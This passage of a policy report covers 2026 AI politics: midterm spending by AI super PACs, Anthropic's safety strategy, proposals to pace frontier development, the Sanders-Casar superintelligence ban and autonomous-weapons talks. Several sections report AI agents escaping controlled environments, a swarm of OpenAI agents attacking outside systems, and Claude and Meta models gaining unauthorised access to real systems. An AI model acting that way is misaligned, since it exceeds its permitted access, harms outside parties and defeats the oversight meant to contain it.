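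| Candidates it backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are misleading because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates who were almost certain to win. A contested race is better evidence, such as the Democratic primary for Congress in June, when the two networks spent heavily against each other over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Sledge calculates from FEC records that they spent $21.3 million for and against him, over two-fifths of their total primary spending. Bores lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Money alone evidently did not decide the race, and Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their spending across 35 elections.

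The victory also hurt the winners, because OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. Both networks then largely avoided close contests, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future and its affiliates did, however, spend more than $4 million on South Carolina's Senate race, where the Republican they backed, Darline Graham, lost a seat her party had expected to hold.

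Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, connects the Democrats' victory in Congress partly to anger about data centers. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. But more than $64 million of that money was cryptocurrency spending on one Ohio Senate seat, so the count is weak evidence about AI. The count also combines AI groups with opposing goals. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, but its candidate in a redrawn Alabama district lost.

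In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But they were not voting on a ban on AGI, and many were thinking of data centers or jobs. Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then supported state regulations that the group's funders oppose.

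Opponents of regulation can still succeed without winning many elections, because a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the vote that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few well-placed allies may be enough to block a law.

### Why a worried company keeps building

Commercial interest easily explains Brockman's donations, but Amodei's position is harder to explain, because he describes AI as a grave danger and runs one of the companies developing it fastest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger depends largely on how people build AI. Since many others can build it too, Amodei reasons, a careful developer reduces the overall risk by taking part. It can publish safety methods, attract the best researchers and press its rivals to copy its standards, which he calls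 a "Race to the Top".

Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after a few such messages. He also admits that this strategy works best when Anthropic leads, but that a leader speeds up the whole field.

Zvi replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race faster towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for trying to be first. His recruitment story is also better evidence about practices that require small sacrifices than about those that require large ones. A company might publish a risk report to attract staff, but it would give up much more by holding back its best model for six months.

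Anthropic has faced that choice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must add as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

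The revision follows the logic of the two-state game, in which holding back alone removes little of the danger. But it also withdraws the promise to pause when safety is most at risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams skimp most on safety when they are nearly level, and the new policy excuses a company from pausing when the race is close. Anthropic could make the change because the pledge was voluntary. A statute with the same wording would also have bound the competitors whose progress made Anthropic reluctant to stop.

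Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out in time.

### From transparency to a slower pace

Anthropic's demands on governments have grown. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of early 2025, it asked them to enforce transparency about developers' safety plans. In June 2026, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a day to say hello. In a framework of the same name, Anthropic asked for regular risk reports and independent evaluators as well as the published tests that California and New York already required. Anthropic had just filed a draft for its share sale, and The Decoder notes that it released a more powerful model in the same week.

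Employees went further in July. Over 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to IFP, a think tank. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. "Automated" here means that AI does the research for the next AI. The quoted request is for the ability to slow down, which governments would have to build first, and not for an immediate pause.

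In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems outside their task, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or act independently to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Current models show the faults that researchers need to study, and he believes even one or two more years could greatly reduce the danger.

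His plan has three steps, and each depends on different people.

| Step | What developers or governments would do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each developer with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents | None for Anthropic, which committed itself at once; he wants governments to require it of the others |
| Coordination among democracies | Developers agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Other developers must take part, and some forms need government support for legal reasons |
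| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | Governments must take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance |

Amodei did not propose to halt training, and he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to protect American models against theft and distillation. A Chinese official would probably see a contradiction if the United States asked China to slow down while trying to preserve its own lead.

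### What the other leaders accepted

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access but set no limit on the pace of development. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could choose not to release what they had built.

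Musk's distinction matters because a developer that withholds a model can still use it privately to build the next one. Withholding the model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it would not prevent the acceleration that worried Amodei, and it could hide that acceleration from outsiders.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but it mentions a commitment to evaluators only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive and defended caution that each company chooses for itself. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models.

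On 23 September, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that both said their companies would slow down if safety required it. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. He asked for international standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments to share warnings. He also said that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

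No developer can show that the risk from a system more capable than people is below one in a thousand, because nobody has a reliable way to measure it. A company that applied Altman's standard strictly would have to stop before building such a system, which he did not offer to do.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make every successive technology it releases safe. His promise, like Musk's, concerns release. Amodei also suggested that governments begin with agreements every country could support, such as a global ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept companies' claims that they are trapped, saying the race is "the product of choices."

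Bengio is right that people choose to race, but a company that chooses freely may still be unable to end the race alone. His remark applies better to governments, which can change every developer's options at once.

### Do developers want rules to keep out competitors?

Critics suspect that a leading company asks for limits to make its position permanent. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters when he called for a slowdown. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, equal precautions leave the order of the teams unchanged, so a common slowdown would tend to protect whoever was leading when it began. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

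Some of Anthropic's requests fit this suspicion poorly. A company that wanted protection would probably want a mild federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In June, Anthropic wanted federal law to override state rules on the specific safety functions it covered. By November, Amodei wanted it to mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he said that obeying it should not protect a developer from liability. Both November positions expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits.

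Its framework also applies to frontier developers, so it would not burden a small firm that builds products on someone else's model. A newcomer trying to train a frontier model would find it harder than a rich company to pay for auditors. Altman's support makes a plot against OpenAI unlikely, but two leading developers can both gain from a rule that keeps out a new competitor.

Chinese developers are the competitors Anthropic most clearly wants to hold back. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Chip controls would help Anthropic commercially whether or not they made AI safer. Because its business interest and its security argument both favor the controls, it is impossible to tell from the policy alone which matters more to the company. That uncertainty is a good reason to let public officials write and enforce the rules,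 as Karpf wants, but it does not show that the rules would be bad.

### Does conditional support cost anything?

The opposite criticism is that the developers have promised very little. A developer that offers to slow down if everyone else does can keep racing until the others agree, and in September agreement looked unlikely. The day before Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI. China called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in political gifts from AI developers, executives and investors, including donors who funded opposing sides. OpenAI's president had already used his own money to fund a campaign against strict rules when its chief executive endorsed pacing.

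The promise to embed evaluators is the best test of the companies' commitments because keeping it did not depend on a rival or a government. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by November. Zvi welcomes this but reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies have carried out only part of what they promised.

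Other commitments do cost money. Anthropic gave about $40 million to Public First Action, whose allies lost the most expensive race they entered. By Amodei's own account, the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

His November essay proposes a law that would restrict Anthropic more, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wants the law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to regulate the pace of development more generally. An American law would bind Anthropic even if China signed nothing. Supporting it carries little risk for the company while Congress is unlikely to pass it, so the real test will be whether the company lobbies for the strict version if a bill gets close to a vote.

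Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he objects only because authoritarian states might get ahead, an agreement that inspectors could verify would resolve his objection. But he also thinks that AI is too beneficial to stop and that careful developers can make it safe, and a treaty with China would not change his mind about either.

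## How has the military argument shaped legislation?

The speed limits Amodei wants would require an act of Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report from September 2026, notes that Congress had so far done little to rein in the industry. Members have proposed many limits, and rivalry with China has influenced which ones they consider realistic. They find it easier to restrict foreign buyers of AI technology, or to regulate how the Pentagon uses AI, than to stop American companies from building it. European lawmakers avoided much of the conflict by exempting their armed forces.

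### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

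The sponsors narrowed their definition between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. The early wording, "match or exceed", would have included AGI. The introduced bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An AI that only equalled people would not be permanently banned unless it met the bill's other test.

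That other test covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example. The test could apply to the systems that some strategists want most. An AI that could cripple a rival's networks in a single cyberattack, as in Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, might be able to do the same to American networks. A developer would have to judge whether its system had this ability before anyone had seen it used.

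Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines using a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938, the Senate bill of 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but instead of requiring a pause, it presumes that general-purpose models above it pose systemic risk and gives their developers extra duties.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that each model would need approval before deployment, and that the department could order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or shut down. Casar said the bill would also immediately halt certain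 abilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI without people.

The pause has no end date, which is a serious weakness. A new cabinet department needs money from Congress and a Senate-confirmed secretary, so a few determined senators could prolong the pause by delaying the funding or the confirmation. A president who disliked the department would have a reason to staff it quickly, but perhaps with people who would approve everything. Because the pause could last four months or four years, nobody can estimate how much military advantage the United States would lose.

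The bill's 20-year maximum prison term would apply to company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law and to individuals acting on their own. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its intellectual property and other assets, and would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". It would be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

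### Would the ban bind the Pentagon?

The sponsors say that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, and neither their one-page summary nor their press release mentions the Defense Department or a national-security exemption. The ban might still not cover the armed forces, because American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court held that the US Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to use a procedure for challenging patents. Whether the ban would bind the Pentagon directly depends on how the bill defines "person" and "entity", and on whether it mentions federal agencies elsewhere.

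The ban would affect the Pentagon in any case, because it gets its most capable general models from companies. If Google and OpenAI could not train a system, they could not sell it to the military. The pause would also affect the Pentagon, by delaying the successors to the models already on GenAI.mil.

A loophole would matter most if the government decided to build superintelligence itself. A secret federal project would have no commercial competitors at home, and the ban would have freed many of the engineers the project needed. Supporters who fear extinction would gain very little if the work moved from a company to a military laboratory. To achieve the bill's purpose, they should name the armed forces in it explicitly, although this would give opponents a much clearer argument about national defence.

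### How the sponsors answer the China argument

The Los Angeles Times describes the prospect of China continuing while the United States slows down as one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions, but this does not show that the argument stopped this bill. The bill was still in committee by autumn 2026, and members had also failed to agree on much milder regulation. Forkast, a technology news site, reported that the bill had no cosponsors and called it more of a legislative marker than a near-term threat to the industry. Sanders thinks President Trump worries mainly about the economic effects of a slowdown. If he is right, the military argument is secondary even for the bill's most powerful opponent.

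Sanders and Casar tried to answer the military argument within the bill. Under it, US policy would be to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent its development anywhere. Sanders compares this to nuclear arms control, noting that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

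The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 is only a partial precedent for the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose. Under the treaty, both countries gave up their intermediate-range missiles and accepted inspections, so neither had to disarm first. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence at home immediately and then look for partners. The United States would be restraining itself alone while the talks lasted, which is when a state is most likely to lose military advantage. If the ban took effect only once China accepted a similar one, it would avoid this problem, but either government could block it by refusing to negotiate.

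Supporters can reply that the United States has less to lose than this suggests. Congress could repeal the ban if talks failed, and American negotiators would be more credible if their own country had already stopped. Export controls could also slow China in the meantime. But China's leaders might see such controls during an American pause as an attempt to preserve the American lead, which would give them less reason to make an agreement.

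The sponsors' best argument is that losing control of AI is itself a threat to national security. Sanders's office cited incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their controls or entered outside systems without permission. According to MeriTalk, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests, and a Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. None of these systems was a superintelligence. The incidents show that developers cannot reliably contain their current models, which is a good reason for stricter testing. They are weaker evidence for a permanent ban, since better containment might have prevented them.

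Sanders had tried another approach in March, with a bill to stop the construction of large AI data centers. congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) explains that the moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on AI safety review, workers, the environment and community approval. The bill would also restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This would give other countries a reason to copy the American rules, but only a weak one if they can make the hardware themselves or smuggle it in.

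### Narrower bills in Congress

Several other proposals show what happens when legislators take military competition more seriously, or try to avoid the subject.

| Proposal | What it would do | Whom it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (2025) | Require evaluation of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers, including those that release open models |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act (2026) | Set a framework for the military's use of advanced AI | The Pentagon |
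| AI OVERWATCH Act (2026) | Control exports of advanced technology to "high-risk actors" | Exporters and foreign buyers |
| S. 2604 (2025) | Create a Pentagon committee on AGI | Nobody |
| S.Res. 490 (2025) | Affirm the importance of American AI "dominance" | Nobody |

Republican senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938 is the closest of these to a development limit. It would require developers to join a federal evaluation programme. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that "deploy" includes publishing an open-source system, so a company could not avoid evaluation by giving its model away. The bill also calls for proposals to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously. Inspectors could use such monitoring to check compliance with an international agreement, so the bill might make a treaty more practical even though it does not require one.

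The China argument is weaker against S. 2938 than against a ban, partly because a military customer would want many of the evaluation results anyway. Some House members see mandatory oversight as urgent for the same reason that Sanders does. In September, a bipartisan group of 10 members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills after autonomous agents escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

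Another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is still a discussion draft. Its first title would regulate frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists the terms this part of the bill would define, including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". These terms suggest a system of safety plans and outside checks, which would be much closer to what Anthropic has asked for than to what Sanders wants.

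Members of Congress have also drafted restrictions on the military's own use of AI. In June 2026, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed prepared a bill on how the Pentagon acquires and tests advanced AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* described it as one of a series of responses from members of Congress who worry that AI could make deadly decisions without human oversight. Senator Mark Kelly has also proposed two bills on human responsibility in defence systems. Such laws would avoid the Pentagon's objection to limits set by suppliers, but not its objections about speed and jamming.

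Such military rules have one advantage over a ban on superintelligence, because members of Congress can attach them to the defence authorization act, which passes every year, and avoid a separate vote. But members who want more autonomy in military systems can use the act too, as the Senate committee did with its proposed robotics command.

Export controls are also binding limits, and they cost American companies money. LegiScan lists the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) as a bipartisan bill introduced in April. Its full title refers to "weaponizable" technology. Members who reject limits on American developers can support this bill without contradicting themselves, because it is meant to slow America's rival. The military argument therefore favours regulation that preserves a lead over regulation that might reduce one, and is not an argument against regulation in general.

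The same preference explains S. 2604. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would require a committee of senior defence officials to study the path towards AGI, its military applications and adversaries' progress, and to write a strategy for adopting AGI. Congress included a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. So Congress has already told the Pentagon to prepare for very capable AI, but has not decided whether to let companies build it.

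The bill's instruction to assess adversaries could help supporters of limits. If the Pentagon found that China was far behind, or was not trying to build AGI, the case for racing would be weaker. But officials who must also plan how to adopt AGI are unlikely to recommend against building it. S.Res. 490 starts from the conclusion that the United States must achieve "dominance" (BillTrack50, *US SRes490*, 2025). A Senate resolution of this kind has no legal force, so it mainly shows where its supporters stand.

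### The administration's position

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report to the government when they trained very large models, with an initial threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It did not stop anyone from training a model. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and replaced it with one that made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy.

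In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a single national approach to AI, challenge conflicting state laws in court and make some federal funding depend on states' compliance. The order justified this policy partly by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It exempted some subjects, including child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so a full override would require Congress or the courts.

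In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Senators had several reasons for the vote, such as protecting children and defending their states' powers. Still, the vote shows that the China argument can lose heavily when it conflicts with interests that legislators care about more.

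States have continued to act in the meantime. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Both are potential presidential candidates, so they may expect voters to reward them for these moves.

The administration prefers voluntary arrangements for frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 created a process that lets developers share models with the government before releasing them publicly. The White House Accord, an agreement with leading AI companies on 29 September, is also voluntary. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill may well cooperate with both, but it can withdraw when cooperation becomes expensive, which is most likely when a dangerous model is also valuable.

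On 19 November Trump rejected "globalist regulation" but said he was open to "reasonable" rules. These statements are compatible if he means that Washington may regulate American companies but should not accept restrictions from an international body. They are harder to reconcile with the China argument, because a domestic rule would leave China free to continue, while an international one could restrain both countries. If military advantage were the administration's only concern, it should prefer a verifiable international limit to an equally strict domestic one.

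The administration has also opposed new regulators abroad. Forkast reports that principles for the G20, which the United States hosted in 2026, advised governments to rely on existing regulators instead of creating new ones for AI. This can work in medicine or banking, where agencies know the industry, but no existing agency has long experience supervising a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system.

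The Trump administration resists binding rules on what AI developers may build, but it requires developers that sell to the armed forces to give up their own restrictions. It cites national security in both cases. Both policies rest on the principle that nobody outside the executive branch should limit what the United States can do with AI, which Congress and Anthropic could both reasonably dispute.

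### How European lawmakers left the military out

The European Union passed a binding AI law in 2024 without having to settle whether safety rules weaken armies. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by governments or private contractors. The law does apply if a military system is later used for a civilian purpose, such as policing, and it covers products intended for both military and civilian markets.

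The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, made a broader exception in its AI convention of the same year. Article 3(4) excludes all matters of national defence, such as an army's development of a weapon, from the treaty. Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, such as domestic surveillance by an intelligence agency, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations.

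These exemptions exist partly for legal reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work. The AI Act also argues that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. The political reason is probably just as important. With military uses exempt, governments that would never let a civilian regulator inspect their weapons could accept rules for banks, hospitals and software companies. The European Commission can now enforce those rules and, Forkast reports, has requested information from more than 30 AI companies.

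Critics object that the exempted uses are the ones in which a mistake could kill the most people. The reply that other law covers these uses is convincing for attacks, because the law of war restricts whom an army may target, but much less convincing for development. The law of war was not designed to determine whether a laboratory has tested a model for deception or can shut it down, which are the questions that matter if the danger is losing control.

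In practice, the gap is smaller while armed forces depend on commercial models. If a company sells the same general model to European businesses and to an army, it has to meet the AI Act's requirements for the commercial product, and the army benefits from the testing. The gap would grow if governments commissioned powerful models solely for military use. A defence ministry that trained its own AGI from scratch could stay outside the Act completely.

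Europe's military exemption therefore suits rules about particular uses better than a ban on superintelligence. A hospital's software can be safe even if a missile's software is not, but if a superintelligence could escape human control, it would be equally dangerous whether a company or an army had built it. Sanders and Casar could make their bill more acceptable to defence officials by adding a military exemption, but they would then be allowing the military to pursue the project they consider most dangerous.

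### What voters want, and what the new Congress can do

Opinion polls are a limited guide to this choice. Neither the Future of Life Institute, in its question about superintelligence, nor NBC, in its question about AI's effect on society, asked people to weigh limits against competition with China. A respondent could expect AI to do more harm than good and still want the United States to build the most powerful systems first.

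Another recent survey, by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, found that 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase. This concern helps explain why Sanders tried to use data centers as leverage for a safety law. The survey does not show that voters would accept a military disadvantage in exchange for limits on AGI. A poll could test that directly by asking people whether they would support a limit if China refused to adopt it, and whether they would support one that both the United States and China had accepted.

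The issue does not divide neatly along party lines. Sanders attended a conference on it in September with Republicans including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Hawley's bill predates Sanders's by a year. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. This support gives the bill credibility but has not yet won it votes.

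The Democrats' victory in November will give supporters of regulation more influence over hearings and committee schedules. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Legislation would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both houses. Evaluation requirements and rules for the Pentagon have a better chance of passing than a ban, particularly if members attach them to a defence bill that the president wants to sign.

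## Why have autonomous weapons talks produced no binding rules?

European lawmakers left the use of lethal force to international law, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to work on an "instrument" for two more years, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Russia did the most to prevent a stronger result, which it could do because the CCW works by consensus. Several other countries that build such weapons also avoided committing to a treaty.

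### A treaty in two parts

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, would prohibit those that behave unpredictably or target people directly, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The Stop Killer Robots coalition would prohibit those that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

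The user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. That makes it hard to take the precautions the law of war requires to protect civilians. A weapon whose effects its user cannot predict or limit is arguably illegal already, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly clarify existing law.

A ban on using autonomous weapons against people would change the law, because enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets and an army may use such a weapon against them if the weapon can comply with the other rules. The ICRC doubts that a machine can comply. One of its legal advisers, Georgia Haines, said that such systems do not understand context as people do and are very likely to misidentify targets, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. A soldier trying to surrender, for example, may look to a sensor much like one who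 is still fighting. Better sensors might answer Haines's objection, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres also objects on principle, saying that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross a "moral red line".

The second part of the treaty would keep other autonomous weapons under human control, for instance by limiting where and how long they operate. It would still allow many of the defensive systems for which speed matters most, such as ships that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. It would also allow drones that hunt for radar. The treaty would restrict offensive operations more, because armed forces could not let a drone search for soldiers by itself after jamming had cut its radio link.

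### How consensus lets one state block a treaty

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has protocols that restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus whether to negotiate a new one. A state that does not intend to join a protocol can therefore stop the others from writing it within the convention.

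RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing The Guardian, notes that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did agree in the early 2000s on a protocol about explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells. Consensus seems easier to reach on cleaning up after a war than on taking away a weapon that a major power wants to use.

A state can also use the consensus rule to weaken a text long before the final decision. It can demand changes to one paragraph after another, and its supporters must choose between a weaker text and none. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule in this way.

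Russia defends consensus as a way to balance humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defence interests, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This argument has some merit because under majority voting, states without advanced weapons could write the rules for states that have them. But under consensus, a single military power can block any change to the rules.

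### The record since 2013

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place from 2014 to 2016. They then created a group of government experts open to all states, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 states agreed on guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

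The group's 2023 mandate was more specific than its 2021 mandate, but neither told it to negotiate a treaty. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). The experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on this task over three years.

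The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so Russia cannot block its resolutions, but they do not bind states or the CCW. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The vote counts below come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for 2023, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* for 2024 and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* for 2025, and The Straits Times for 2026.

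| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | States' views and a report on them |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW experts' draft |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The full General Assembly votes separately from its First Committee. On 1 December 2025 it adopted that year's resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In that resolution, the Assembly asked the CCW to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiations". Press reports attributed the October 2026 vote of 163 to 5 to the General Assembly, but an ICRC statement shows it took place in the First Committee, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

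Total support in the committee has hardly changed, but the list of opponents has. In 2023 Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against the resolution, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. In 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States changed its position after a change of government, but the request had also changed. The 2023 resolution asked states for their views, which commits nobody to a treaty.

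Willingness to negotiate has grown faster than the vote totals suggest. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states said they were ready to negotiate in September 2025. By August 2026 more than 70 states had done so, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were just over half of the CCW's parties, which would have been enough to win a vote but was far from consensus.

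### The summit in Spain

Even a non-binding text can fail to win support. In February 2026, governments met in La Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Under the proposed declaration, they would agree to keep people in charge of military AI, test it, assess its risks and be open about how they use it in decisions.

Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the summit's text. The United States, China, Russia and Israel were among the 50 that did not. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's text in Seoul in 2024. China had rejected that text but accepted the first summit's, in The Hague in 2023. Governments thus became less willing to sign as the summits moved from general principles towards practical steps.

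Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described the situation as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*. Each state fears that a rival will break the rules and exploit its restraint. If that fear is the only obstacle, the situation is closer to a stag hunt, and reliable inspections could make an agreement possible.

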